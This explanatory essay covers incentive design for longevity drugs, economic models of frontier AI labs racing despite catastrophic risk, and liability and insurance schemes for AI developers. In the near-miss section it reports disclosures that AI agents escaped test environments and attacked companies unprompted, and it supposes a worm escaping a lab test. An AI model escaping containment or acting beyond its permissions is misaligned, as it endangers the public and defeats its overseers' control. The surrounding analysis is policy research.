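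The prize doesn't depend on a patent, so a team could win with an exercise programme or an old drug. But the rules reward quick improvement. A drug that didn't make anyone stronger this year but halved the rate at which they lost strength over the next 20 years would look like a failure, even though that is what slowing ageing means. The organisers have chosen a question that a trial can answer by 2030, much as Unity chose knee pain. The $81 million also wouldn't cover the later work, since the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives estimates that final-stage trials for a single disease can cost $500 million or more.

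### Did earlier incentives work?

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is the best-known success. It gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for drugs against rare diseases and a tax credit for half the cost of trials, which Congress has since cut to a quarter. Companies had brought fewer than ten such drugs to market in the previous decade, and the FDA has since approved hundreds. Better genetics and high prices explain some of the growth. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), by the economist Wesley Yin, found a large and lasting increase in new trials after the law for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary one for the rarest, where even a subsidised drug had few buyers. In later work, Yin found that companies had also claimed the benefits for narrow subgroups of common diseases. A reward for drugs against ageing would encourage similar relabelling,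 since almost any drug for heart disease or diabetes acts on something that changes with age.

The evidence for vouchers is weaker. Thomas Hwang, Florence Bourgeois, Jessica Franklin and colleagues (2019) studied the programme for rare childhood diseases and found no increase in the number of drugs that entered human trials, but drugs already in trials moved from the first stage to the second more often. Vouchers have also rewarded old work, as in 2009, when Novartis received the first one for a malaria drug that it had been selling abroad for years. A company can't rely on a voucher that it might earn in 15 years' time, because Congress may let the programme lapse. It let the childhood programme expire at the end of 2024, and a House committee voted 47–0 the following September to restore it (Boggs (2025), in *Trying again*).

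A purchase guarantee promises companies a market instead of a bonus. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy poor countries pneumococcal vaccines, which prevent pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers received an extra payment on early doses in return for a low price on later ones. *Advance Market Commitments* (Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines had qualified for the scheme and that immunising more than 150 million children had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Pneumococcal vaccine also reached poor countries faster than rotavirus vaccine, which had no such guarantee. But two of the three vaccines were already in late development when the scheme began, so it is good evidence that companies will build factories for a promised market but much weaker evidence that they will invent new drugs for one.

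Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studies how vaccine policies affected research, though they were not meant to encourage it. In 1986 the US government set up a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines, which protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to cover flu vaccines. Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with others whose policies had not changed, and found about 2.5 times as many new vaccine trials but no increase in earlier-stage research. Companies seem to have tested existing ideas that had not been worth testing before.

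The sums that drew these responses were large. Pierre Dubois, Olivier de Mouzon, Fiona Scott Morton and colleagues estimate in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015) that one additional new drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra revenue. The XPRIZE award or a typical voucher supplies only 3 or 4% of that. Either might persuade a company already close to developing a drug, but would probably not lead to many new ones.

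### Drugs for people who are not ill

Patients with rare diseases or advanced cancer often have no other treatment, so regulators accept more side effects and smaller trials. Insurers also pay very high prices for drugs that only a few patients take. These conditions don't apply to a drug that tens of millions of healthy people might take for decades. So although the results of the Orphan Drug Act and the Breakthrough designation show that companies respond to money and advice, they don't show how strongly companies would respond to similar incentives for drugs against ageing.

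Vaccines are a closer match to drugs against ageing because healthy people take them, and they show how demanding the safety tests can be. The FDA approved RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, in 1998 after trials in about 10,000 infants. Its maker withdrew it the next year because it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. The next two rotavirus vaccines each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

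If none of the 3,000 people taking an anti-ageing drug in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 injuries among 10 million users. Better measurements could show sooner that a drug works, but would not reveal rare or slow harms any faster. A drug approved after a three-year trial would still need a large study of its users, and the company would have to plan for that cost.

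A purchase guarantee seems the most promising of the older tools because it would also reassure companies that payers would buy the drug. Its sponsors would have to define success in advance, which the dispute over measurement makes difficult but not impossible. They could promise to buy a drug that reduced new cases of several named diseases over six years, without waiting for agreement on a marker of ageing. They could also withhold part of the payment until a larger study had checked for rare harms. Finkelstein's results suggest that such a promise would mainly lead companies to bring forward drugs they already have.

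Old drugs have a safety advantage because millions of people have already taken them. Most of this experience comes from patients with a disease, but there is still far more of it than for any new compound. Penzenstadler suggested that trials of old drugs could cut costs by collecting less safety data, under international guidelines that companies seldom use. Push funding is most clearly useful for these trials, since a company can rarely profit from testing an old drug.

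## Why do AI companies race despite the danger?

Frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, do not face the long wait that discourages drug companies, and the largest rewards may go to whoever is ahead. Leaders of several frontier labs have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building it quickly. Perhaps they don't believe their own warnings, or perhaps each thinks the others would handle the technology worse. Economists have mostly studied another explanation, that the labs would all prefer a slower race but each gains by speeding up, like the two newspapers that both print an unchecked story.

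### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

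Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, s, slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5 while µ stays at 1, the chance of disaster falls to zero. A larger µ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting safety.

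The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. For two hostile teams with µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its own safety precautions until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

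The model is very simple. Teams choose their safety once and cannot react to each other, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### What would make a lab wait another month?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through a more detailed case. Three labs enter a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

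The danger comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both, and a year of it cuts all later danger by about 64%. Delay therefore means that labs know more when they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for longer.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might occur. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For example, an H of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. The saving from a month of delay is the amount by which H would fall if every lab took a month longer.

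A lab that chooses for itself accepts another month only if this saving is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Under a common rule for all labs, another month is worthwhile if the saving is at least r.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate per month | 0.25% |
| κ | How much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize for the winner, as a share of the labs' total value | 0.5 |

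AI companies race for commercial leadership. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

The formula follows from what a single lab gains and loses by waiting. A month's delay costs it 0.25% of its expected value, because its profits come later. It also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs another 2.5%. In return, a catastrophe that would ruin the lab becomes less likely, but the hazard falls only a third as much as if all three labs had waited. The full saving must therefore be at least three times 2.75%:

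3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, or about 8.3%

If the three labs wait together, nobody's odds change. Each loses only the 0.25% and gets the whole saving. The hurdle for a racing lab is therefore 33 times as high as it is under a common rule.

When the three labs race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all waited another month, it would fall to about 73% and each lab would be better off, but no lab gains by waiting alone.

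| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

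The common rule comes close to a ban on capability research. The labs still finish in under six years because their computing power doubles every six months. Governments might find it easier to agree on a delay of no more than a year, but that would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### The prize and the shared danger

Competition for the prize and an externality both discourage a racing lab from slowing down. The externality is that a lab that slows down also protects its rivals but gets nothing for protecting them. Gan estimates how much each force matters by removing them one at a time, but the estimates depend on which is removed first.

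Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and then removing the externality cuts it to 6%. In that order, the contest seems to account for 91% of the difference. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the difference. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. Neither order is more correct than the other, because the two forces multiply each other. When a lab gets only a third of the benefit of waiting, each of its reasons to hurry, including the prize, counts three times as much. A policy that made labs bear the full risk of their own research, as lawsuits or insurance might, could therefore help a great deal even if the contest continued.

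A lab that slows down alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. If one lab slows to the pace that the rule would set, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of the one the rule would bring. That is still a large benefit for the world, but the lab that slows down has almost no chance of winning the prize.

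Racing also cancels part of the benefit of extra safety work. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would then prevent less harm, so the labs would speed up and the chance would fall only to 66%, losing about a quarter of the gain. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, all of them would put the remaining 75% into capability and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Gan therefore expects the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 to reduce the danger somewhat but not to slow the race.

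In the model, complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab immediately published its capability discoveries, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But real labs would probably publish late and keep their best ideas private, and foreign competitors could use whatever the labs did publish.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and sets κ so that this split is their best choice. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed pace, but not to show that labs race.

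If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month and a common rule reduces the danger to about 4%. The contest's average share of the difference drops to 44%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed pace, because discounting and the externality alone make labs go faster. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of disaster at 5 to 10%, though those answers did not assume a rapid takeoff. Someone who accepts such a figure has less reason to worry about the prize and more reason to worry about who bears the risk.

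The benefit of waiting also depends on safety research making progress. If the labs learned nothing from it, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them. The model's common rule serves only the labs' joint interests. It leaves out what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour a slower pace, and what the public would lose by waiting for better AI, which would favour a faster one. So the direction of Gan's result seems more reliable than any single number.

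### Could rivals hold back without a rule?

In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

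Whether firms race or pace depends on how large the danger is compared with the profits from speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard from racing is below this amount, both do better by racing, so pacing cannot last. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing cannot last.

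Between these two values, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so this range runs from 0.5 to 1. With the hazard at 0.9, each firm is worth 0.40 if both pace from the start and about 0.34 if both race, by their formulas. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced throughout.

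This is more hopeful than the newspaper case, where printing immediately is best whatever the rival does. In the middle range, a firm wants to race only if it expects its rival to race, so trust might be enough to prevent a race. Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms that keep to the threshold can then grow faster without danger. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs offset some of the safety gains by speeding up.

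Trust requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can keep a new model secret for some months, it can build a lead before its rivals respond. In part of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the secret period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten it.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. In their model, teams choose only once, so knowing a rival's position can only change how much risk a team takes. Firms that can respond to each other can also punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment deters it. AI labs release models often and watch each other closely, so the newer model seems the better guide to ordinary competition. It may be less reliable near the end of a rapid takeoff. In Gan's scenario, half of the gain in capability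 and three quarters of the hazard fall in the last three of the 18 months, which leaves little time to notice that a rival has cheated and respond.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

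Suppose a founder values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −600. If only a rival builds AGI, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so staying out is worth −120. If both build it, the chance rises to 25%, but the founder has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Joining is then worth −112.5, so the founder joins, although both would be better off if nobody built AGI. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. If disaster would ruin both countries whoever caused it, fear of disaster gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

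Models differ on how much one firm's restraint would help. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to safer development, and all of them may gain. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat if the prize is large, but if it is small compared with the rest of a lab's value, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up. Nobody has good data on which case is closer to the truth.

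### Do customers reward safety?

Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Travel agencies, for example, might use the model as a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses some of its reputation. The agencies can collect data to train the model further or pay the supplier to do so.

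In the model, fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let an agency take business from its competitors. Each agency therefore generally invests more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. That may be good for travellers, since they gain some of the profit the industry loses. But competition doesn't always increase total investment, because it also reduces the profit from each sale and so the reward for making the product safer.

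The supplier may invest too little in safety because it gets only part of the value it creates. Its safety work helps every agency at once, but each agency bargains over the fee. The agencies would be willing to pay more if they could act together. In Tsoy's model, the supplier invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by use. A legal minimum standard would also raise investment, though a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

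This incentive is real and probably explains much of the effort AI companies put into preventing rude, false or embarrassing answers. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the argument doesn't extend to them. Customers can learn which model makes fewer everyday mistakes because those mistakes are frequent, but experience can't show them which model is less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened. After a large enough disaster, they may have no chance to switch.

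A more basic difficulty is that the buyer bears very little of the harm. If a safer model would reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic, a travel agency that paid extra for it would get the same protection as competitors that paid nothing, and its purchase would hardly change the supplier's decision. Some dangers also arise inside the lab before there is anything to sell. And because Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, it doesn't include a race between labs.

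Market demand may still help indirectly. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak data, and some methods for achieving this could also help people control more powerful systems. A lab might also lose customers after a small accident that showed that a larger one was possible. But customers don't reward a lab for preventing a danger they can't see.

### What the labs have done

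Labs sometimes hold a model back. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November, after other researchers had built something similar. In 2022 Anthropic kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic may have lost an early lead by waiting, and the delay did not prevent a race.

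More often, labs add precautions and release the model anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, after tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. In a post about changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it could introduce such precautions on its own at reasonable cost. This is roughly what the race models would predict, since a filter on dangerous answers costs a lab much less than a delay of several months.

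Labs have also copied one another's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which had hoped for such a "race to the top", says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but most of these efforts were voluntary.

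Several labs have since made their safety promises depend on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that it might follow its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

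Anthropic made the clearest change by dropping its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the commitment, and Firstpost reported that it ended in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

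Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it has the same weakness, because a lab can be confident only if it can see what its rivals are doing.

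Anthropic argues that if one careful lab paused, the world could become less safe because the least careful developers would then set the pace. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint instead lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But Gan treats all labs as equally careful at a given speed, so this result doesn't test Anthropic's claim, which could be true if labs differ a lot in how they handle a dangerous AI system. The claim is also very convenient for any company that considers itself the responsible one, and several labs could make it at once.

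Anthropic gave other reasons for its decision besides competition. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it harder to persuade others to act. It also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible without government help. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but wasn't wrong. He also reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered the decision a broken promise.

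These statements are only moderately good evidence for the race models. A company that wants to abandon an expensive promise has good reason to blame its rivals, and a lab whose leaders privately thought the danger small would behave in much the same way. Support for a limit on everyone is somewhat better evidence, because a lab that only wanted an excuse would not need to ask for a limit. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon backed him. They also cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

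## Can liability and insurance make AI companies bear the risk?

In Gan's model, making each lab bear the full danger of its own research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, even if labs kept competing for the prize. The oldest legal tool for this is tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. It compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, because they have to pay for the losses they cause.

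### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose a new AI model has a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The industry's usual precautions cost $100 million and cut the chance to 2%. Another $80 million in precautions would cut it to 1%.

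| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Lab's expected cost under negligence | Lab's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Usual and extra | $180 million | $100 million | $180 million | $280 million |

The extra precautions are worth taking because they cost $80 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, but only a lab under strict liability would pay for them. The negligence column assumes that courts accept the usual precautions as reasonable care. In theory, courts should require any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice they mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if every lab is careless,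 courts may accept that as reasonable care.

Strict liability also discourages haste. Under a negligence rule, a lab that meets the standard of care pays no more in damages if it releases models twice as fast. The main objection is that a strictly liable lab might hold back useful models, because it would pay for all the harm they caused while much of the benefit, such as a new medicine, went to other people. That seems a good reason to confine strict liability to severe harms.

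*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that negligence is the default standard of liability in the United States. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Frontier AI might qualify, but judges rarely add to the list. Makers of defective products also face stricter rules in many states, though most courts have treated software as a product only when it is part of a physical one.

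Under either rule, victims have to prove what caused their injury. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The lab can also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crime, although that is harder if it has publicly warned of such misuse.

### Lawsuits and new laws

Most cases so far concern ordinary products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated its app as a product. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven more families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

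The largest payment came from a copyright case, in which Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. That is about eight days' revenue at the company's recent rate.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and prove causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of negligence, but only for individuals' injuries and losses.

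American legislators are trying both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June of that year, would protect developers from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes with AI, if the developers publish details of their models. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI. Since January 2026, defendants in California have been unable to escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

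### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

If a company worth $800 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it could pay only 16% of the damages, even if it sold everything at full value. A company that cannot pay for the harm it might do is judgment-proof, and the threat of lawsuits deters it too little. Each dollar of harm in such a disaster counts for at most 16 cents in its decisions, and probably much less, because most of its value comes from future profits that investors would no longer expect. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so tort law provides no deterrent against one.

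The labs' growth has made them better able to pay for smaller disasters. Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that private insurers would cover for one company. In 2025, Google and Microsoft could, but many start-ups, perhaps including Anthropic, probably could not. Anthropic now has roughly $250 billion on hand after its stock market listing, though it has promised to spend far more than that.

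To his own surprise, Trout came to think that the AI race and the neglect of rare dangers were bigger problems than companies' inability to pay for the accidents they cause. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is plausible, but they might behave differently if they stood to lose trillions.

### Charging for near misses

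The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the money while the company still exists. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of the $5 trillion disaster. The company could pay $800 billion towards the disaster, leaving $4.2 trillion uncovered. At a 0.1% chance, that is an expected loss of $4.2 billion. To recover this through the small accident, the court would have to divide it by that accident's 1% chance and add $420 billion to the damages. The company would then face the full expected cost of its decision.

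But $420 billion is 4,200 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Courts also usually award them only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the award tenfold. Labs would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses.

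In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm that escaped from a lab's test and spread around the world. Some near misses have already happened. By October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies without being instructed to (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Weil's proposal would let courts penalise an AI developer for the harm it risked as well as the harm it caused. But this works only if someone has suffered a loss and is willing to sue, and a company that has lost little may prefer to settle quietly.

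### When do insurers reduce risk?

Governments could also require labs to buy insurance. Labs would then pay premiums now for losses that might come later, and insurers would have a reason to inspect them. However, the insured may take less care because someone else will pay for the harm (moral hazard). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect.

Insurance can either reduce or increase the harm it covers. In studies that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it, while insurance against severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, reduced it. American drivers who let insurers monitor them became about 30% safer. By contrast, some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients keep damaging information about their security out of court, which lowers the insurer's costs without making anyone safer.

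Trout looks for conditions that separate the successes from the failures. Frontier AI meets only some of them.

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, so that inspections repay their cost | A handful of labs |
| Policies large enough to endanger the insurer | Existing policies exclude or cap most catastrophes |
| Clear, strict liability, so that legal manoeuvres save little | Mostly negligence, with few precedents |
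| A risk that changes slowly enough to study | Capabilities change within months |
| Accidents instead of deliberate crimes | Both, since criminals may misuse models |
| A specialist insurer, ideally one that its customers own | None for catastrophic AI risks |

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good but won't without a law. Requiring many businesses to carry about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would sell policies cheaply and wait to see what went wrong. He would instead require only the leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, for at least $2 billion each, and bar them from using insurance companies they own. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide joint cover if they didn't form one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence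 Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but his plan would not obviously give it much business.

The premiums alone would hardly influence a large lab. Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10% of the sum insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars, based on conversations with them. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A discount for safety would be worth less than a day or two of sales. Insurers would have more influence through their power to refuse cover, since a lab without it would have to stop. The insurer would then in effect be a regulator, and most of the experts it would need work for the labs.

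### What insurers sell now

Without such a law, many insurers are reducing their cover. In July 2025 the organisation that writes standard American policies published wording that excludes harm from generative AI. A marketplace counted 2,369 state-level records of such exclusions in force by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The broadest version excludes injury and property damage, and could apply to a builder who used AI for a single estimate. According to Saini, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion and said there had been very few claims.

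Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re has insured against AI models becoming less accurate since 2018, and the start-up Armilla, backed by Lloyd's of London, began covering AI errors in 2025. The comparison relies largely on public marketing, so an insurer might still dispute a claim.

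These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI. Insurers find it hardest to cover a fault in one widely used model that harms thousands of their customers at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that three providers account for over 80% of business use. They think that private insurers could survive a disaster costing the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to cover most of the losses from a much larger one.

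### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of damage to the public. All plant operators share about the next $13 billion, whichever of them caused the accident. The Act caps the industry's liability there and leaves the rest to the government. Much of western Europe has a smaller system of layered cover under the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

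The cap is a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, whereas the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008. Trout and colleagues note that the system has made the US government a little money, but that is because no American accident has been costly enough to reach the government's layer. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, more than ten times the two American layers combined.

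Removing the cap would not have solved the problem. Japanese law made Fukushima's operator strictly liable without limit, but the company could not pay and the state had to rescue it.

The insurers' pool that covers American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges less for safer ones. It was already insuring Three Mile Island when a reactor there partly melted down in 1979. The accident turned the public against nuclear power, and operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the institute and uses its findings to set premiums. Trout credits this arrangement with a large improvement in safety.

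The American system subsidised the plants, and insurers' inspections probably made them somewhat safer, but much of the improvement came only after a serious accident. Insurance also doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the federal regulator could close a plant. The institute once had a company's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to that regulator.

AI labs would find it harder to copy this. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. A lab that let its rivals inspect its work might lose its lead.

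### Making labs pay for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one lab causes a disaster and cannot pay all the damages, the others should cover the rest. If the company in the $5 trillion example had four rivals of the same size, the five together could in theory pay 80% of the damages instead of 16%. In practice, the disaster would probably destroy much of their value too.

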